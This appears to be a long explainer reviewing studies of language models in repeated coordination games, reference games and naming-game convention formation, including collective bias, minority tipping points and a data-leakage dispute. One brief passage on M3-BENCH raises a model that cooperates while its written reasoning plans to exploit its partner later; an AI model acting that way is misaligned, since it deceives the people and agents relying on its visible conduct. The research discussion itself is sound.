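If they always choose football, she earns 100 points over ten rounds and he earns 70. If they take turns, each earns 85, for the same total of 170. Taking turns is also stable, because a player who breaks the pattern gets nothing in that round.

Players who choose at random do much worse. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each player mixes the options so that the other has no reason to prefer either. If she chooses football with probability $p$, he earns an average of $7p$ from football and $10(1-p)$ from ballet. These are equal when $p=10/17$. By the same reasoning, he chooses football with probability $q=7/17$. They then match with probability

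$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=\frac{10\cdot7+7\cdot10}{17^2}\approx0.48$$

and each earns about 4.1 points a round, less than half of the 8.5 they would average by taking turns.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people often converged on taking turns. They still have to settle whose preferred option comes first. Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternates between the options, starting with the one its partner prefers. When the program played a copy of itself, the two never chose the same option in ten rounds, because each chose the other's preferred option in the first round, its own in the second, and so on.

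### GPT-4 and the alternating program

In a study first released in 2023, Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on 144 games with two players and two options. Each game lasted ten rounds. The prompt explained the payoffs in words, called the options J and F, and listed the results so far. The models ran at temperature 0 and had to answer with a single token. Later researchers have reused this design.

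The researchers scored each model by its earnings as a percentage of the most it could have earned. GPT-4 reached 99% in games where one outcome is best for both players, 87% in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 80% in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. The 80% is better than it seems, because two players who took turns perfectly in the game above would reach only 85%.

GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes poorly against the alternating program. It chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so it matched the program in five of them and earned 50 points. Following the program's pattern would have earned it 85. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, or presented the game as a cooking competition.

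Repeatedly choosing one's favourite option can pay off if the partner chooses it too. For example, GPT-4 and Llama 2 matched on GPT-4's favourite in every round. But the alternating program keeps alternating whatever the other player does, and its pattern is obvious after a few rounds.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players earned 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player earned 0. When its partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated again. A purely selfish player who knows when the game will end does best by defecting, so GPT-4's behavior was not necessarily wrong. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again.

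### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

GPT-4 failed to alternate even though it could predict the program's pattern. Akata and colleagues tested this by asking it to predict its partner's next move. As a player, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When it read the same game as an outside observer, it did so from round 3.

Riemer and colleagues found the same gap in rock-paper-scissors. Here too, a model can continue "J, F, J, F" without any idea of a partner's mind. GPT-4 also made the predictions in separate runs, and when it had to choose with a single token, it may not have made any prediction.

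Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before making its own, a method they call social chain of thought. GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5 and matched the program in eight rounds out of ten. Random switching would not explain this, because the switches have to come in the right rounds. But when the players swapped roles, making the program the first player, GPT-4 matched it in only three rounds out of ten, compared with five without the prediction step. Each result seems to come from a single game, so neither is strong evidence of how reliable the method is.

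The experiment with people is stronger evidence. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds of each game, telling them their partner could be a person or an artificial agent. The partner was always GPT-4, which used the prediction step with only one of two groups. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched more often and earned more when GPT-4 predicted first. The data were about 81 times as likely if the step affected people's scores as if it did not. For scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ratio was 0.2, which favours no effect. People were also more likely to believe the predicting version was human.

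More matches could mean that GPT-4 took turns or just that it gave in more often, and people could earn more either way. No two people played each other, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with a human partner.

The simplest explanation for the improvement is that the prediction puts the partner's likely move right before the question, and the model only has to copy it. Reasoning models can make this prediction without being asked, so they may not have GPT-4's problem.

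### What newer models do

The broadest recent comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with prompts based on those of Akata and colleagues. It classed six of the games as coordination games: two versions of the Battle of the Sexes, two stag hunts, a focal-point game and matching pennies. In the standard stag hunt, two players who both hunt the stag get 4 points each. A player who hunts a hare always gets 2 or 3 points, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

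On average, each of the 25 models matched its partner in 62% to 85% of rounds, with no consistent difference between developers. These rates don't show that newer models have learned to take turns, because in the Battle of the Sexes a player who always gives way can match as often as one who alternates. In the Stag Hunt, two players who both choose hares also count as fully coordinated, even though they earn half of what they could.

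Matching pennies is an odd game to include because one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so good players should match about half the time. If all six games counted equally, a model that played matching pennies well and matched in every round of the other five would score only about 92%.

The nine frontier models played only against fixed programs, once per program in each game. One of these programs alternates in the Battle of the Sexes. The published data should show whether the models follow it, but Affonso doesn't report this separately.

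The models differed much more in how often they cooperated. In ten games where players are tempted to benefit at others' expense, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites a review that found people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Affonso considers the developer the best predictor of cooperation, but models from one developer can differ widely. Google's cooperation rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, yet the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Only the cheaper models, not the frontier ones, also played against one another, which may explain part of the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6.

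The change since GPT-4 is clearer in the last round. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not adjust its play at the end of a game, but Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. Gemini's switch shows that a model can take into account how much of the game is left, although it may have learned to defect in the last round from textbooks, where this is a standard result. Developers have since released newer generations of these models.

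### The same games in other languages

Translating the prompt doesn't change the payoffs, so it should not change how a model plays. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FAIRGAME* with four models in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, using translations corrected by native speakers. In the Battle of the Sexes, all four models were most cooperative in French. Across this game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, Mistral Large's play varied most between languages, while Llama 3.1 405B's was fairly consistent.

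Each player's prompt also described it as "cooperative" or "selfish", and coordination dropped sharply when players were called selfish. These words may be stronger in some languages than in others, so some of the differences between languages could come from how the two adjectives were translated.

All four models matched more often as the Battle of the Sexes went on. By the tenth round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched almost every time and GPT-4o did moderately well, but Llama was still largely uncoordinated. These results also don't show whether the players took turns.

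*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, let players exchange messages before each round in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. GPT-4o coordinated less well with messages than without them. Llama 4 Maverick's coordination declined slightly over the game when it could send messages, though in Vietnamese it earned at least as much with them as without them. The results varied a lot between runs, so these differences are uncertain. One possible reason messages did not help more is that players are no closer to a match if both announce their own favourite or both offer to give way.

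### Descriptions that become shorter

Partners who talk can also develop a shared name for something. Psychologists study this with reference games, which Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs used in a 1986 study. A speaker and a listener see the same pictures in different orders. The speaker describes one picture, the listener tries to pick it out, and both learn whether the choice was right. Each picture comes up several times.

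Robert Hawkins and others have found that people's descriptions get shorter as the game goes on and settle on a few words from earlier rounds. They compare this to a patient who first asks a nurse for the back-pain medicine in the small blue bottle and a week later just asks for "back meds".

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) gave five models the speaker's role, with GPT-4 as the listener. They took the pictures from 54 recorded games between people. Each game had four similar pictures, which came up six times each. They measured the length of each description and how many of its words weren't in the previous description of the same picture. They didn't count dropped words as a change, because people drop words when they describe the same picture again.

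None of the five models became more concise without being told to. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words, while the other two, both open models, mostly repeated themselves. When the prompt asked for no more information than necessary, GPT-4 and Claude used fewer words but kept changing them. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude behaved like people only when the prompt told them to shorten their descriptions, reuse earlier words and then keep the resulting wording.

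GPT-4 did better as a listener. Its accuracy rose over the game much as people's did, so it could follow a shorthand that people had developed even though it did not develop its own.

The models may have kept track of what the listener knew and still written long descriptions. Writing a long description takes a person time and effort, but the game gave the models no reason to be brief. They may also have learned in training that people prefer thorough answers.

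Two later studies trained models to be concise. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) used a game without pictures, in which the speaker describes one of four everyday objects without naming it. A dustpan might be "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into". Newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still did not form short shared descriptions by themselves.

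The researchers then trained open models on examples from 2,000 television scripts. The training favored a full description when something was first mentioned and a shorter one when it was mentioned again. In the object game, which was not part of the training, the models' messages became up to 26% shorter over the game, and the listener got better at identifying the objects.

Hua and colleagues compared the models with people who played 200 games as speakers. They excluded 35.5% of these people because their wording kept changing, which the researchers attributed to a misunderstanding of the instructions. That explanation may be right, but the exclusion leaves a group whose wording is more consistent than that of speakers in general.

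*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes models trained on simulated picture games and rewarded for both success and brevity. Over the course of games with abstract shapes called tangrams, their messages became 29% shorter and their success rate rose by 27%. Models rewarded only for brevity also wrote shorter messages, but communicated less successfully.

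These results show that models can learn to shorten descriptions without confusing the listener. They are weaker evidence that a model keeps track of what a particular partner knows, because a general rule of using fewer words the second time could produce much of the effect. A stricter test would replace the listener halfway through. A model that keeps track of what its partner knows should then go back to full descriptions.

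### Good reasoning and poor communication

A player can also reason well about a partner and still communicate badly. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, scored 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, including repeated games, group dilemmas and games with hidden information. They calculated the action score from moves and results. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the players' written reasoning, and a language model also classified their messages. The table shows some of the scores out of 100 for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker:

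| | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: action / reasoning / communication | Kuhn poker: action / reasoning / communication |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86 / 82 / 89 | 72 / 70 / 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 / 91 / 90 | 85 / 83 / 78 |
| GPT-5.1 | 96 / 93 / 88 | 90 / 87 / 76 |
| GPT-5 pro | 94 / 96 / 79 | 88 / 92 / 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 92 / 97 / 72 | 85 / 94 / 50 |

Two reasoning models, GPT-5 pro and DeepSeek's Speciale, have the highest reasoning scores in the table and the lowest communication scores, a pattern Xie and colleagues call "overthink-undercommunicate". The size of the gap between a model's two scores is hard to interpret because they measure different things. Comparing models is more informative, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 communicated much better in the same games.

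Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not have produced its move, but argue that a mismatch between the two is still worth knowing about. For example, if a model cooperates while writing about how to exploit its partner later, its moves alone would not reveal the risk. Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, though the researchers report that their main conclusions held with other judges.

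Xie and colleagues also conclude that people are markedly more consistent than models across action, reasoning and communication. This holds for the reasoning models but is less clear for the others. In Kuhn poker, people's three scores are within 4 points of each other and Claude Opus 4.5's are within 7, but in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the spread is 7 points for people and 3 for Claude. Averaged over all the games with hidden information, which they consider the most complex, the spread is about 7 points for people and 2 for Claude.

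## How groups of models settle on a shared word

A player with a single partner can learn that partner's habits, but in a group where partners change every round, it has to guess what someone it may never have met will choose. Researchers study this with the naming game, which they used in simulations of very simple agents and in experiments with people before trying it on language models.

### The minimal naming game

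*A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a version of the game in which each agent stores only a list of words for one object. All the lists start empty. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer. The speaker sends a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

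A game between three agents might go like this:

| Step | Speaker and hearer | Word | Anna's list | Ben's list | Carla's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna to Ben | blik (new) | blik | blik | |
| 2 | Carla to Ben | dax (new) | blik | blik, dax | dax |
| 3 | Ben to Anna | blik (match) | blik | blik | dax |
| 4 | Anna to Carla | blik | blik | blik | dax, blik |
| 5 | Carla to Ben | blik (match) | blik | blik | blik |

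The outcome depends on chance. If Ben had picked "dax" at step 3, Anna would have added it to her list, and the group might have ended up with "dax".

Large groups go through the same stages. The agents first invent about half as many words as there are agents. The words then spread and the lists grow, until matches become common and one word takes over quite suddenly. The number of pairings needed to reach agreement grows roughly as $N^{1.5}$ for $N$ agents, so a group twice as large needs about 2.8 times as many. The agents always reach agreement, even though they have no goal or score and store nothing about one another.

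### People naming a face

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had people play a similar game online. In each round, two players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't. They saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know how many others were playing.

When any two players could be paired, every group of 24 agreed on one name within 20 to 22 rounds. Groups of 48 and one group of 96 also reached agreement. No group agreed on a single name when players could meet only four fixed neighbours. Local clusters settled on different names, and after 25 rounds partners still matched less than 75% of the time.

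Some names might have been popular from the start, so Centola and Baronchelli also ran trials with a fixed list of ten names and got the same results. Each player saw the list in a different order. In a survey afterwards, everyone in the freely mixing groups could report the group's most popular name, though nobody knew how many people were using it.

### Twenty-four copies of one model

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced the people with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model. A program paired the agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the letters in a new random order each time and included the agent's last five interactions and its score over them.

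The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", with no mention of a group, and asked which letter Player 1 should pick. If an agent had played with five different partners, its prompt attributed all their choices to a single Player 2. Ashery and colleagues had the model give its answer before its reason because written reasoning could introduce biases of its own. A limit of six tokens left almost no room for the reason. They also tested the models on the rules, the history and the scores, and the models mostly answered correctly.

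The models tested were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. Groups of each model settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by about round 15. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. Their speed is hard to compare with that of people because a round may not contain the same number of pairings in the two experiments.

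Copies of one model also share biases, which can make agreement easier. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, nearly all of them started with "A", and it became the convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar effect in groups of 24 agents, using twelve open-weight models. When every agent saw the ten names in the same order, groups agreed largely because their members already preferred the same names. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters, so list order can't explain their result.

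### How a group comes to favour M

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, though all the letters were equally good. This happened even in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, whose agents showed no clear preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues call this group tendency collective bias.

To trace its origin, they reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. After one interaction, an agent has one of four memories, all about equally likely:

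| Own letter | Partner's letter | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q | M | 95.1% |
| M | Q | 0.5% |
| Q | Q | 0.3% |
| M | M | 99.0% |

The agent nearly always keeps a letter that matched and otherwise switches to its partner's letter. The average chance of choosing M is

$$\frac{0.951+0.005+0.003+0.990}{4}\approx0.487$$

which is still close to even. Because the first interaction almost fixes the agent's second choice, only its second partner's letter remains open, and this gives eight likely memories after two interactions. In the next table, each pair of neighbouring rows is the same history with Q and M swapped.

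| First interaction (own, partner's) | Second interaction (own, partner's) | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M, Q | 54.9% |
| M, Q | Q, M | 84.8% |
| Q, Q | Q, M | 93.6% |
| M, M | M, Q | 15.9% |
| Q, M | M, M | 100.0% |
| M, Q | Q, Q | 0.4% |
| M, M | M, M | 99.9% |
| Q, Q | Q, Q | 1.1% |

These average 56.3%, so the agents now lean towards M. If an agent treated the letters alike, each pair of rows would add up to 100%. The last two pairs almost do, but the first adds up to 139.7% and the second to 109.5%. Nearly all of the bias therefore comes from the top four rows, where the agent's latest attempt failed. In all four, the agent has seen one partner play M and another play Q, and the model tends to break this tie in favour of M.

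A rough calculation shows how this lean can grow. Suppose a share $m$ of the agents choose M. Two agents who match on M keep it, and two who match on Q keep that. They mismatch with probability $2m(1-m)$, and each then chooses M with probability $b$. The share in the next round is

$$m'=m^2+2m(1-m)b=m+(2b-1)\,m(1-m)$$

If $b$ is 0.5, M's share tends neither to rise nor to fall, and chance decides which letter wins. The top four rows of the table average 62.3%. With $b=0.623$, M's share rises from 50% to 56% after one round, 82% after six and 95% after eleven. As M becomes more common, more agents match on it and keep it. These figures only illustrate the process, because the real agents remember five interactions and may respond to a mismatch differently as their memories fill.

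Groups of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3 agents settled on M over Q in all 40 runs with each model, although individual Llama 3 agents had chosen Q slightly more often at the start. Llama 2 groups settled on M in 36 of 40 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups in 26 of 40. The Claude result is weak evidence of bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Results also varied with the pair of letters. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24.

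The word "collective" describes where this bias shows up, but it can mislead readers about the cause. The percentages in both tables describe the choices of a single model given a particular memory. A researcher could therefore find the asymmetry without running a group, by giving one copy of the model mirrored histories and comparing its answers. A test with an empty memory misses the asymmetry because it doesn't put the model in a situation where the asymmetry affects its choice.

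Ashery and colleagues also tested whether instruction tuning was responsible for the preference, using the base version of Llama 3.1 and two random strings in place of Q and M. The base model had almost no preference at first. After one interaction, it chose one of the strings 63% of the time, averaged over the four possible memories of that interaction, so a model can develop such a preference without instruction tuning. But the base model often dropped a string that had just produced a match, so it isn't clear that a group of base models would agree on one.

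### Overturning a settled word

A group that has settled on a word may keep it only until enough members insist on another. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* with 194 people in ten groups. Each group first agreed on a name for a face. The researchers then added a "committed minority" of confederates who always gave the same alternative name.

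The old name survived in the five groups where the confederates made up 21% or less, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. Most of the other players switched in the five groups where the confederates made up 25% to 31%. In one comparison, a group that switched had just one more confederate than a group that didn't. Centola and colleagues don't expect the tipping point to be 25% everywhere. In their simulations, for example, it is higher when players remember more past rounds.

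Ashery and colleagues ran the same kind of test with models. They started each group with memories containing only M or only Q, then added agents that always played the other letter. The table shows how many of these agents it took to convert the group:

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
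| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The range from 2% to 67% is much wider than in the human experiment, and at 67% the committed agents are no longer a minority. M was harder to overturn than Q except with Claude, as one would expect if the groups lean towards M. The Llama 3 figures are less comparable with the rest because those agents remembered only three interactions and the researchers ran each test three times.

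The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Every agent remembered only successful rounds with Q, yet the group soon switched to M and stayed there. The table of eight memories suggests why. After two matches on Q, an agent played M 1.1% of the time, while after two matches on M it played Q only 0.1% of the time. When an agent strayed to M, its partner would then usually follow. Stray choices of M were therefore more frequent than stray choices of Q and more likely to spread. The same may hold with five interactions in memory, but these figures don't establish it.

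This is a problem for calling Q a convention in that group. Everyone used it and everyone did well with it, but the agents didn't keep to it. (Whether a lasting choice like M is also a norm depends on how members treat those who break it, and the naming game gives them no way to react except by choosing a letter.)

### Larger groups are more predictable

Running thousands of live models for hundreds of rounds is expensive. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by extracting the models' choice probabilities in advance. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, an agent can have only

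$$\frac{4^{6}-1}{3}=1365$$

different memories. The researchers gave each model a prompt for every memory and recorded the probability of each word. In the simulation, an agent simply looks up the probability for its current memory and draws a word, so no language model is running.

The researchers checked this shortcut against live models. For each of 64 memories, they compared the probabilities extracted from Microsoft's Phi-4 with 1,000 live answers. The two differed significantly for four memories, about as many as would be expected by chance. Groups of live models also chose each word about as often as the simulated groups did. The lookup table is therefore a good substitute for models that answer immediately in this game, but we can't use it to predict what models would do if they reasoned first or received a different prompt.

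Flint and colleagues used eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his", from a test of stereotypes. They used probabilities from Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his", though single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference. The words are only labels in this game, so a group's choice of "her" is little evidence of how a model treats women.

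Larger groups settled on the favoured word more often. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at four increasing group sizes. Above some threshold size, all groups that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

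Chance matters less in large groups for the same reason that a large poll is more accurate than a small one. If 24 agents each choose between two words at random, the share choosing M typically differs from one half by about 10 percentage points. That is more than the six-point lean in the Q and M example, so the less favoured letter can easily get ahead early and win. With 10,000 agents, the typical deviation is only half a point, and the favoured letter nearly always wins.

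For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the random simulation with an equation. If $s_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, then

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}s_i\,s_j\,P(i,j\to k)-s_k$$

where $P(i,j\to k)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ ends up with memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. The sum counts the agents that have memory $k$ after their latest interaction, and the last term subtracts those that had it before. Nothing in the equation is random, so the same starting point always leads to the same result.

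Not every group reached agreement. Large Llama groups never settled between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", although small ones did.

### Who meets whom

In all these simulations, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same extracted probabilities to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks, where each agent meets only its neighbours. Some networks gave every agent four neighbours. Others had a few hubs with many neighbours and a large number of agents with few.

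For three of the four models, sparser networks took longer to agree, up to twelve times as long. The winning word differed between networks in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that reached agreement in every network, both with GPT-4o. In one of these, "tall" won almost every run against "short" when any agent could meet any other, but "short" won at least 94.5% of runs when each agent had four neighbours.

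A sparse network could also help groups agree. Llama groups never settled on either "old" or "young" in a mixed population, but they always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the connections before every pairing, the groups again failed to agree, so agreement evidently depended on meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

They also measured what share of agents had to be committed to overturn a settled word in a network of 10,000 with large hubs. The median was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. The cases behind these medians varied widely, from some Llama groups that again gave up their word with no committed agents to 27 conditions in which at least 95% of the group had to be committed.

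Passaro and colleagues warn that tests in which any two members of a group can interact may make the group look more stable than it would be on a real network. This was true of GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups, whichever of the two words they had settled on. But Llama groups that had settled on their favoured word were easier to overturn when any two members could interact.

Neighbouring agents can agree most of the time even when their group has no single shared convention. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 games with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each game had 16 agents, who each had three neighbours and chose from ten letters. By the end, partners matched in 85% to nearly 100% of pairings, depending on the network and on how much the agents remembered. But many groups were still using several letters, because different neighbourhoods had settled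 on different ones. Groups whose agents remembered ten interactions kept more letters in use than groups whose agents remembered two.

### What agreement says about reasoning

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also looked for a simple rule that would reproduce the agents' choices. The best of those they tried is called fictitious play. If $b_i$ is the share of remembered interactions in which the partner chose letter $i$, the rule gives that letter the value

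$$U_i=100\,b_i-50\,(1-b_i)=150\,b_i-50$$

and favours the letter with the highest value. In practice, this means choosing the letter that partners have used most often. The rule fitted Gemini's choices better than one based on which letters had earned the agent the most points. When the researchers gave 240 of the histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, these models made the same choice as Gemini about 95% of the time.

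Mehdizadeh and Hilbert describe the rule as belief-based because $b_i$ estimates what the next partner will do. But a program can calculate $b_i$ by counting letters, without representing the partners as having minds. The prompt also steered the models towards this rule by telling them to use the history to decide which letter was most likely to match.

The same rule fits much of what Llama 3.1 did with Q and M. When the two partners it remembered had chosen the same letter, it chose that letter at least 98.9% of the time. Its preference for M mattered when they had chosen different letters, because the count was then tied.

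Agreement in a group is therefore weak evidence of social reasoning. The agents in the minimal naming game reach agreement without any model of the other agents. Ashery and colleagues found that this game also reproduces how the success rate of their model groups rises over time. The lookup tables in the two larger studies reach agreement too, though they can't reason while they play. The separate dispute over whether the models had read descriptions of these experiments doesn't affect this point, because a model that had never seen one could still succeed by counting.

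People may not need much social reasoning for this game either. Centola and colleagues predicted 80% of their participants' choices with a rule that picks the name with the best expected reward, given roughly the last dozen interactions. But people can also form expectations about the group, and those who could report its most popular name evidently did. The prompt in Ashery and colleagues' experiment described only one other player, so nothing in it would lead the models to form expectations about a group.

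A better test would make counting and reasoning lead to different choices. Suppose an agent's group has settled on Q, and the agent is told in its prompt that its next partner comes from a group that uses M and knows nothing about the agent's group. An agent that only counts past choices will play Q, while one that considers what this partner knows should switch to M.

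## Whether the models are repeating experiments they have read about

Researchers have published work on the naming game since the 1990s, and language models train on research papers. The groups of models that agreed on a letter may therefore have been repeating a result from their training data. How much this matters depends on what the models learned and what the researcher wants to conclude.

### Four things a model may have learned

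| What the training data contained | Example | Conclusion it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| The test item and its answer | The Maxi story, with "cupboard" as the answer | A high score shows an ability that extends to new items |
| The structure of the task | Many games that reward matching choices | The model worked out how to play from the rules alone |
| The published result | Papers reporting that groups settle on one name | The model's result independently confirms the human one |
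| How people generally behave | Stories in which newcomers copy everyone else | Models would behave this way without human examples |

The main worry with story tests is that models have memorised the items. Memorisation matters less for the naming game, which has no correct letter to remember. A model's knowledge of published results matters most when researchers use models as stand-ins for people, because a model that has learned an experiment's results can't provide independent evidence of how people behave.

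A model's general knowledge of human behaviour is contamination only in a loose sense, since it comes from nearly everything people have written. People also bring such knowledge to experiments, and some know the theory as well. Economics students, for example, are more likely than others to play some games as theory predicts.

A description of what models do is just as accurate if they are repeating experiments they have read about. For example, a company's AI agents might settle on a shared word because they learned the habit from a paper, but they would still have settled on one.

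### Two objections to the naming-game result

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes two objections to the experiment by Ashery and colleagues. One is about a line of code that makes two agents delete all their other words when they match, as in the standard naming game. Barrie and Törnberg argue that this makes later matches on the same word more likely. If so, it would be trivial that a model then picks that word.

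Barrie and Törnberg's other objection is that the models have already learned about this kind of game. They gave 14 models the rules and asked each one, ten times, whether the setup resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted convergence, but less reliably. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the experiment can't show whether models form conventions as people do or reproduce what they have learned about such games.

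Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original experiment, responded in August 2025 with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They argue that the models treat the game as having a single partner, so they can't be imitating a known result about groups. They also argue that always sticking with the first successful choice would prevent a group from agreeing, and that familiarity with the game doesn't explain collective bias, takeovers by a minority, or groups that change their word on their own.

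### Whether the deletion rule affected the models

The objection about the code seems to concern a different program from the one that ran the language models. Ashery and colleagues describe deleting words only in the theoretical naming game, which they simulated for comparison. The language models could still choose any letter after a match, and earlier failures stayed in the prompt. For example, one memory in the results contains a mismatch between Q and M followed by a match on M. The deletion rule would have removed the mismatch.

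The code's documentation supports this reading. Barrie and Törnberg link to a line in NG_module.py, in a copy of the code called *AI-norms*, hosted by cjbarrie. According to the README in that copy, this file is one of two scripts that generate data for the theoretical game, and other scripts run the language models.

Flint and colleagues' later study of group size also leaves out this deletion. Each agent stores every new interaction and, once its memory is full, drops the oldest one, whether or not the players matched. Most groups still agreed on a word.

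Oddly, Flint Ashery and colleagues don't mention any of this. They defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game and write that it "is implemented accordingly", as if it had applied to the models. The prompts and memories in the original article are better evidence than this defence, and they refute most of the objection.

### What knowing the game can explain

Barrie and Törnberg show that many models can classify the game when asked, but most of the answers follow from the prompt. The rules reward a match and penalise a mismatch, so someone who had never heard of game theory could recommend repeating a choice that had just worked. The question about convergence also assumed that the game would converge. The 14 models included only one of the four from the original experiment, Llama 3 70B, and a later version of another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

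Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. The models always answered one player, which is the natural reading of the prompt. Models that predicted convergence were therefore probably predicting that two partners would settle on the same choice. This is good evidence against the idea that they were following a known result about groups, but they could still have used knowledge of two-player games.

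Both sides rely here on models' answers to direct questions. These answers may have little to do with how the models play, especially when they can write no more than six tokens.

The argument about sticking with the first success answers the objection only if agents never change their letter after that success. Suppose 24 agents pair off and choose between two letters at random. On average, three pairs will match on Q and three on M, and if those twelve agents never changed their letter, the group could never agree. But a model can favour a successful letter and still respond to later failures. An agent that plays whichever letter its partners have used most often does both, and it could have learned this rule from two-player games.

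Collective bias is harder to attribute to the literature, since no publication gives a reason to prefer M to Q. It might still come from training, for example through associations with the letters. The bias shows that the models weren't copying published experiments in every detail, but they may still have relied on relevant examples to work out how to play.

Minority takeovers show that agents respond to their partners instead of settling on a predetermined letter, but an agent that counts its partners' choices would respond in the same way. The models' tipping points were often far from the one published for people, which is better evidence that the models are not repeating experiments they have read about.

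The best evidence in the reply is that the Llama 3.1 groups switched away from Q unaided, even though they remembered only successes with it. A model following the textbook advice to repeat a success would have kept using Q. Only one of the four models switched this way.

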